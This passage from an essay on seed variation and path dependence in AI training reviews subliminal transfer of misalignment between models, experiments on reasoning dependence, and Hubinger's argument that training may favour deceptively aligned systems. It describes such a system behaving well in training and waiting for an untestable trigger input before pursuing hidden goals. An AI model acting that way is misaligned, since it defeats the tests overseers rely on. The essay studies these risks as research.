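The model, Qwen3-8B, read a group conversation, reasoned in writing, and then chose to speak or stay silent. To measure how much the reasoning influenced this decision, Mendi and Bent either cut the reasoning off halfway or replaced it with neutral filler of the same length, and counted how often each change altered the decision. The original model changed its decision in 27.7% of cases with half of its reasoning and in 40.3% with filler. The difference of 12.6 percentage points measures how much the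 content of the first half kept the model to its original choice. The filler control is necessary because any disruption of the reasoning pushed the model toward speaking.

They then trained the model with three seeds to make correct decisions, and with three more seeds under a reward that also encouraged dependence on its reasoning:

| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions only | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
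| Correct decisions and dependence on reasoning | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

On the second seed with the simpler reward, the model abandoned its original choice more often with half of its own reasoning than with filler. All three results for that reward were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.020, 0.0015 and less than 0.001. A researcher who had trained only one model could have found a significant result and concluded either that the reward preserves the influence of reasoning or that it reverses it.

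Like the error bars in the Greek experiment, these p-values account only for variation from the choice of test items. Here, unlike in the Llama-3.1-70B case, the difference between seeds is too large to be noise in the test. The results for seeds 2 and 3 differ by 0.18, roughly six times the standard error that their p-values imply.

The comparison of rewards has the same problem. The second reward's average is higher by 0.056, but with three runs each that difference has a standard error of about 0.054. Mendi and Bent conclude that comparisons of rewards should count training runs, not test questions. The experiment covers one small model and one task, and it measures the link between reasoning and decisions, not misalignment. As with Feng and colleagues' models, which varied widely in how often they admitted failure, reinforcement learning with an unchanged reward produced very different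 behaviour.

### Subliminal learning

A model's starting weights can also determine what it picks up from another model. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described *subliminal learning*, in which a trait passes from one language model to another through data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Their basic experiment had four steps:

1. Give a model, the teacher, some trait, such as a liking for owls.
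2. Have the teacher write sequences of numbers, and discard any output that contains anything else.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the original model, the student, on those numbers.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

After training, the student chose owls much more often. Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues used a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output, but students trained on the remaining numbers still sometimes gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

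The transfer generally failed when the teacher and student came from different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were an exception. They could pass traits to each other and, according to an OpenAI developer, started training from the same weights. The failures between other models suggest that the numbers did not carry a hidden message about owls, since any capable model should have been able to pick one up.

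Some simple mathematics explains why the starting point matters. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights of both models, and suppose the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. For any input, the teacher's output then shifts by about $J\Delta$, where $J$ is a table of how strongly each output responds to each weight. If training penalises the squared difference between the two models' outputs, one small step of gradient descent moves the student's weights by

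$$\delta = \eta\,J^{\mathsf T}J\Delta$$

where $\eta$ is a positive number that sets the size of the step. Comparing the direction of this step with the teacher's change gives

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \geq 0$$

The student's step therefore never points away from the change that gave the teacher its trait, whatever the inputs are. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version. The argument fails if the student starts from different weights, because most of the difference between the models' outputs is then unrelated to the trait, and the student's table $J$ is different too.

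For example, suppose a network has two weights, $u$ and $v$, both starting at 0. Its answer to a number question is $u + v$, and its liking for owls is $u$. Giving the teacher a liking for owls raises its $u$ to 1, so its number answer also becomes 1. A student that learns to give this answer changes both weights equally and ends at $u = v = 0.5$, with half of the teacher's liking for owls. If a different student network's liking for owls is $u - v$, the same training brings it to the same weights, but its liking for owls is still 0.

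On this account, a trait is encoded as a change relative to particular starting weights. Two networks trained from different seeds could both like owls, but the numbers that pass this trait between copies of one network could fail to pass it to the other. This fits the evidence that independent runs often represent the same information along different axes. The experiments do not show that the seed determines which traits a network acquires, because the researchers chose the trait.

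The finding also complicates research on emergent misalignment, because most of the training examples come from language models. If a related model wrote the data, some of the misalignment might come from a hidden signal in it rather than from the bad advice. To avoid this, Zhang and colleagues included human-written answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. Fine-tuning on the most downvoted answers still caused broad misalignment, and fine-tuning on the most upvoted answers caused less.

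## What seed variation can and cannot show about learned goals

Retraining a network with new seeds shows whether the finished networks differ, but not whether a network's goal depends on the course of its training. The term "path dependence" covers both claims, but either can be true without the other. Differences between runs weaken audits. Dependence on the course of training may let developers change goals by intervening early, even when every seed produces the same result.

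### Chance and history

Suppose a developer changes the early part of training and leaves the rest alone. History matters if the change still affects the finished network. Combining this with the ordinary seed test gives four cases:

| | An early change fades | An early change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Seeds agree | Logistic regression | Image classifiers that see part of the data first |
| Seeds differ | Each run is a fresh draw from one distribution | Small language models from different pretraining runs |

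Logistic regression is a linear classifier, so every run moves toward the same solution wherever it starts. *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* (2019) tested the effect of training history by splitting a dataset in two and presenting the parts one after the other. This did not significantly harm logistic regression.

Neural networks given the same treatment consistently did worse on new images than networks trained from scratch on all the data. Retraining from scratch with many seeds would never reveal this, because every run would follow the same course. The depot's parcel classifier could behave similarly. If colour is easier to learn than weight, every run may learn the red rule first and then have no errors left to correct, so all seeds would agree. But if the developers began with parcels that had no labels, the network might learn the light rule and keep it.

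Runs with different seeds can also end differently when history doesn't matter. A well-shuffled pack of cards gives a different hand each time, whatever its order before the shuffle. Training would be like this if each run ended at a solution drawn at random from a fixed set, whatever happened earlier in the run. An early intervention would then have no lasting effect, and examining a half-trained network would not help predict the final one.

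Chance and history both mattered for Yang and Park's small language models, because differences due to the pretraining seed survived fine-tuning.

Deliberate changes to early training can have lasting effects on larger models too. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four versions of a language model that differed in what their pretraining text said about AI. All four then received the same fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and the same preference training on 270,000 pairs of answers. Preference training teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The models pretrained on positive text about AI were still more aligned than the baselines. *Value Drifts* (2025) tracked the views that models expressed on topics such as immigration during fine-tuning and preference training. Standard preference training did little to change the values that fine-tuning on example answers had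 set.

These results don't isolate the effect of training order, because the four models in the first study were trained on different text overall, and a procedure that ignored order could still produce different models from different data. Mutlu's experiment isolates order better, because both networks in each pair were trained on the same digits in a different order. After 50,000 shared updates, the two networks in a pair classified an average of 2.6% of test images differently across five pairs with ordinary ReLU neurons, and 1.4% across five pairs with the modified activation function. This suggests that network design affects how long an early difference lasts.

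### Training as a random draw

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested how closely real training resembles a draw from a fixed distribution. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is gradient descent on small random batches. They compared it with an imaginary procedure that keeps drawing random weights until it finds a network that fits all the training data. This procedure has no history, because each draw ignores the ones before it. It returns a function $f$ that fits the training data $S$ with probability

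$$P_B(f \mid S) = \frac{P(f)}{P(S)}$$

where $P(f)$ is the probability that random weights compute $f$, and $P(S)$ is the total probability of all functions that fit the data. If random weights compute the red rule three times in a million and the light rule once in a million, and nothing else fits the depot's data, the procedure returns the red rule 75% of the time.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a million networks with two hidden layers to separate even digits from odd ones, using 10,000 images. Training stopped as soon as a network classified them all correctly. The researchers identified each trained network by its answers to 100 test images, which allow about $10^{30}$ different sets of answers. For the random draws, they used a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly only when the layers are infinitely wide.

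The same few tens of functions accounted for 90% of the results of both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each function usually agreed within a factor of ten. The trained networks had an average error of 1.88%, and the random draws had 1.61%. Results were similar for other designs, datasets and versions of gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues conclude that a network's inductive bias comes mainly from its design and starting distribution, with smaller effects from settings such as the batch size and learning rate.

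The matching frequencies don't show that history is irrelevant. The frequencies for gradient descent measure how many starting points lead to each function, so they could match even if the starting weights completely determined each run's outcome. Every run also followed an ordinary course of training, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of an unusual one.

The comparison is also limited to ordinary test images, on which networks that follow different rules can count as the same function.

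Joar Skalse, a co-author of the study, defended the findings in *Why Neural Networks Generalise*. One reader objected that many of the plots were far from exact agreement and didn't rule out a bias from gradient descent. After an exchange with Mingard, the reader accepted that most of the bias comes from elsewhere. Another reader suspected that longer training would look less like random drawing. The study had partly tested this by continuing some runs for 64 passes through the training data without training errors, and the agreement remained similar.

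In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) drew random networks directly instead of using the Gaussian process, which limited them to tiny problems. They kept 2,000 networks that correctly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. These averaged 82.8% accuracy on new images, while networks trained with gradient descent averaged 96.3%. An earlier team had found the two methods about equal, but Peleg and Hein traced that result to poorly chosen starting weights that made gradient descent almost stop once it fitted the data. Wider networks did better with gradient descent but not with random drawing, so some of the bias must come from gradient descent itself.

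The amount of training data may explain the conflict. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) used a counting method from physics to estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy. The networks had 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each +1 or −1. As the training set grew from 30 to 600 images, the advantage of gradient descent over random drawing generally shrank. Mingard and colleagues' close match with 10,000 images fits this trend.

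*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) extends this kind of calculation to a language model, estimating how likely random weights are to behave almost exactly like a trained Pythia model with 31 million parameters. This gives a probability for only one network. Testing the random-draw picture would require comparing such probabilities with how often training reaches each outcome across many runs.

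Random drawing is therefore a reasonable approximation for small classifiers with plenty of data, but this is much less certain for learned goals. More data does not help when two rules fit all of it, and these experiments did not measure how often training produces each rule.

### Rare outcomes

Suppose each run independently has a probability $p$ of acquiring some dangerous trait. The probability that none of $n$ runs has it is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that a clean record leaves open with 95% confidence:

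$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Runs, none with the trait | Highest rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 512 | 0.6% |
| 1,500 | 0.2% |

PolyPythias has ten runs in each group, and MultiBERTs has 25 runs. These suites are large by the standards of pretraining research, but a goal that appeared in one run in ten could be missing from either. Researchers need about 1,500 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing an outcome that occurs once in 500 runs. With 100 runs, the chance is 18%.

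Seeing an outcome once doesn't determine its rate precisely either. One of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's 512 maze agents strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The 95% interval for the frequency of such agents runs from about one in 20,000 to one in 90.

Rare outcomes matter because developers may deploy the result of a single run widely. A recipe that produced a dangerous goal once in 500 runs on average would pass almost any affordable seed test. If developers then used it for 100 training runs, there would be an 18% chance that at least one produced the dangerous goal.

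### Limits of seed tests

The formula assumes independent runs, but fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share everything that pretraining fixed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned seven models with 14 seeds each, the pretraining seed accounted for 89.9% of the variance in the outcome. A standard correction for grouped data divides the number of runs by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the size of each group and $\rho$ is the share of variance between groups. Here that is $1 + 13 \times 0.899 \approx 12.7$, so the 98 fine-tuned models give about as much information on the average outcome as eight independent ones. For a trait fixed entirely in pretraining, they count as only seven runs, and seven runs without the trait are still compatible with rates of up to 35%.

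A seed test also doesn't reveal which source of chance produced a difference. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separated two sources for BERT by pairing every set of starting weights for the final layer with every data order. Yang and Park did the same for pretraining, combining ten sets of starting weights with ten data orders. A seed's original score didn't predict how well its starting weights did with other data orders ($r = -0.12$) or how well its data order did with other starting weights ($r = 0.02$).

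They conclude that success depends on the combination, but they trained each combination only once. If any change to a run produces a new random result, as Summers and Dinneen's one-bit experiment suggests, the grid would look much the same even if every combination were equally likely to succeed.

The test must also be able to tell the goals apart. Most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents behaved alike when choosing between a yellow gem and a red line, but differed when the line was green. If a test reveals a goal in only half of the runs that have it, the highest plausible rate doubles, so ten runs that don't show the goal are still compatible with a rate of up to 52%. A test can also suggest that agents have different goals when they differ only in what they can detect.

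Most of these experiments also use small networks, which may not represent large ones well. Larger Pythia models make more similar predictions across runs, which suggests less variation at scale. But a large model may be capable of goals that a small one cannot have, such as behaving well in training to avoid modification, and experiments on small maze agents cannot show how often large models learn such goals.

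### Hubinger's argument about deceptive alignment

In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger argues that training favours deception whether path dependence is high or low. He assumes that training is demanding enough that a system must fully understand what its developers want. Three kinds of system could then perform perfectly:

- An *internally aligned* system has the intended goal built into it.
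- A *corrigibly aligned* system aims at whatever its developers want, using its own understanding of the world to work out what that is.
- A *deceptively aligned* system has some other long-term goal and behaves well only so that training leaves that goal alone.

If path dependence is high, the likely outcome depends on which route offers quick improvements. Internal alignment happens only if training perfects the goal before the system understands that it is in training. Hubinger thinks this unlikely, because refining the goal brings diminishing returns and training will also improve the system's knowledge of the world. Corrigible alignment requires the system to identify exactly whose wishes count. He compares this to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Each mistake lowers performance, and correcting them all takes many steps.

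He thinks deception needs only one simple change, making an existing rough goal long-term. A system that wants gold coins forever and understands its situation can work out that, for now, it should do what the developers reward. Its performance then becomes as good as its understanding allows, so training puts little pressure on the goal to change further.

If path dependence is low, only the properties of the finished systems matter, and Hubinger compares them on simplicity and speed. Specifying a complex intended goal takes more information than referring to the developers' wishes. Almost any long-term goal is enough for deception, so the simplest deceptive system can be very simple. Deceptive systems are slower, though, because they have to reason from their own goals to good behaviour.

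Hubinger doubts that a preference for speed will prevent deception. He points out that networks only just large enough to fit their training data often do worst on new data, and concludes that pushing strongly for speed would make systems less capable. In his 2022 talk, he leaned slightly towards low path dependence.

Robert Kirk disputed several steps. He argued that making a goal long-term may not be simple, because the system must already be able to plan over long periods. A system's goals and its knowledge of the world probably share internal concepts, so improving one would improve the other, leaving no gap between them for deception to close. To imitate the training objective, a deceptive system also needs an internal representation of it. An aligned system could point to the same representation, so its goal need not be more complex.

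David Johnston questioned whether the first half of the argument concerns path dependence. As he reads it, each training step reduces error on all the data, so reordering the data would not change the result. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano found Hubinger's estimate of a 60% chance of existential catastrophe from deceptive alignment "quite implausible" and put the total risk from misalignment this century at perhaps 20%.

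A commenter, TurnTrout, challenged Hubinger's example of a classifier that always learns colour instead of shape. He argued that image networks rely on texture because developers train them on small random crops, which rarely contain a whole shape. Networks given larger crops, he said, reliably learn shapes. Hubinger replied that data and inductive bias always work together. Either way, agreement between seeds would not show that the network's design determined the outcome, because the cropping was the same in every run.

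Seed experiments can help to decide which half of Hubinger's argument applies, but comparing the runs' behaviour can't test his conclusion. If every run behaved well, they might all be aligned or all be deceptive. When a reader suggested testing systems on unfamiliar inputs, Hubinger replied that a deceptive system could wait for an input that developers cannot produce, such as the factors of some enormous number. The system could check the factors with one multiplication, but finding them for a test may be infeasible.

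Hubinger measures the difficulty of avoiding deception in bits, where each bit halves the odds of an aligned outcome over a deceptive one. A disadvantage of 10 bits would mean roughly one aligned run for every 1,000 deceptive ones. Developers could then find an aligned system by retraining repeatedly, if they had some way to recognise it. A disadvantage of 10,000 bits would make retraining useless, and they would have to change the training process.

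### How much path dependence to expect

Test scores replicate across training runs, and so do some broader traits, such as the Greek reasoning that all three of Kirouane and Petrocheilos's runs learned. One commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, which defines path dependence, would have bet that most current designs have "basically no path dependence", because results replicate so well. But McCoy and colleagues' copies of BERT handled whole classes of sentence differently despite having nearly identical scores.

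Another commenter replied with an experiment on a small two-layer network trained on toy data. Training with an L1 penalty, which pushes weights towards zero, produced a different boundary between the classes than training without one. Applying the penalty for only the first 100 steps or so produced a third boundary, which lasted for at least 5,000 further steps.

The same commenter argued that even perfect agreement between seeds would not establish low path dependence. If only one in $10^{15}$ runs reached a different solution, finding it by retraining would take about three quadrillion runs. But selecting an outcome that rare takes only about 50 bits, which a simple early nudge such as the temporary penalty can supply.

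The first commenter agreed that a deliberate nudge could probably do this but would not call it path dependence, because the path hardly matters for ordinary runs. Hebbar and Hubinger's definition, however, includes sensitivity to early interventions. Under either definition, a developer who repeats a standard recipe needs to know how much ordinary runs vary, while one who wants to steer training, or fears that someone else will, needs to know what a nudge can do.

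A third view is that low path dependence is much harder to establish than high path dependence. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show that a training process is sensitive to something. Showing low path dependence would require proving that two networks with different weights are equivalent on practically all inputs. This is a good reason to distrust agreement on a few tests, though a developer may need only a narrower result, such as agreement on whether to deceive users. The commenter also suggested assessing path dependence separately for each training process, so that developers could choose processes with the amount they want.

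One commenter expected the path dependence that matters for safety to arise mainly where a model's behaviour affects its own training data, as in reinforcement learning. For example, an agent that happens to find the red channel useful in its first few mazes will reach more objects that are visible in red, and these successes train it to rely on red even more.

Feng and colleagues found large differences between seeds in reinforcement learning, as did Mendi and Bent, which is consistent with this view. Neither team tested it directly, because neither compared its results with training on a fixed record of the same behaviour. Feedback also can't be the only cause of such differences, since McCoy and colleagues found large ones with fixed training data.

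### A forking test for goals

A better experiment would combine new seeds with branching. Researchers would train 20 agents from different seeds in an environment where two goals earn the same reward, such as the yellow-line maze. Halfway through, they would make ten copies of each agent and continue training each copy with different randomness. Finally, they would test all 200 agents in levels where the goals lead to different places.

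Suppose that in 9 families all ten copies learn goal A, in another 9 all ten learn goal B, and the last 2 families split evenly. Score each agent 1 for A and 0 for B. Half of the agents learned A, so the total variance is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Within the 18 uniform families the variance is 0, and within the 2 mixed ones it is 0.25, which gives an average of $2 \times 0.25 / 20 = 0.025$. The share of the variance that was settled before the fork is therefore

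$$1 - \frac{0.025}{0.25} = 90\%$$

Ordinary reruns could not provide this information, because very different families can produce the same totals:

| Result in 20 families of ten | Agents with goal A | Variance settled before the fork |
|---|---|---|
| 10 families all A, 10 all B | 100 of 200 | 100% |
| 9 all A, 9 all B, 2 split evenly | 100 of 200 | 90% |
| Every family splits evenly | 100 of 200 | 0% |

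Chance variation within families slightly inflates the figure. If nothing were settled before the fork, families of ten would still differ by chance, and the formula would give about 10% on average. The standard correction lowers the 90% in the example to about 89%.

Adding families is more useful than adding copies, because if the first half of training settles the goal, ten copies of one agent provide little more evidence than one. A third goal that appeared in none of the 20 families could still occur in up to 14% of families in general.

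As in other branching experiments, the researchers should fork training at several points and test each parent agent when they fork it. A goal may be settled before anyone can detect it. For instance, half-trained agents might all still wander at random even though small differences in their weights already determined what each would later pursue. An early audit would then fail to detect the goals, even if 90% of the variance in them was already settled.

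Researchers running a forking test also have to decide what the copies of a network inherit. *Training Memory in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes three ways in which earlier training can influence later steps: the running averages kept by the training algorithm, the choice and order of examples, and the position the weights have reached. It reports that there is no agreed method for separating these effects. Researchers could copy only the weights into some families of networks, and both the weights and the running averages into others. Agents that learn from a replay buffer would need a third version, with the buffer copied too.

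If all 200 agents learned the same goal, there would be no variance to divide, and the test would show only that chance had little effect. To also test the effect of training history, researchers could deliberately change the early training of half the parents, for example by briefly training them with only red lines, and then train every copy the same way. The unchanged families would show how much difference to expect from chance, a comparison Mutlu's experiment lacked.

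Training 20 agents for half of a run and 200 copies for the other half takes as much compute as 110 full runs. Runs on Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simple maze took 40 minutes each, and at that speed the experiment would take about three days on one graphics chip. It would take far more compute for large language models. It would also not detect a deceptive goal unless the final tests could elicit it.
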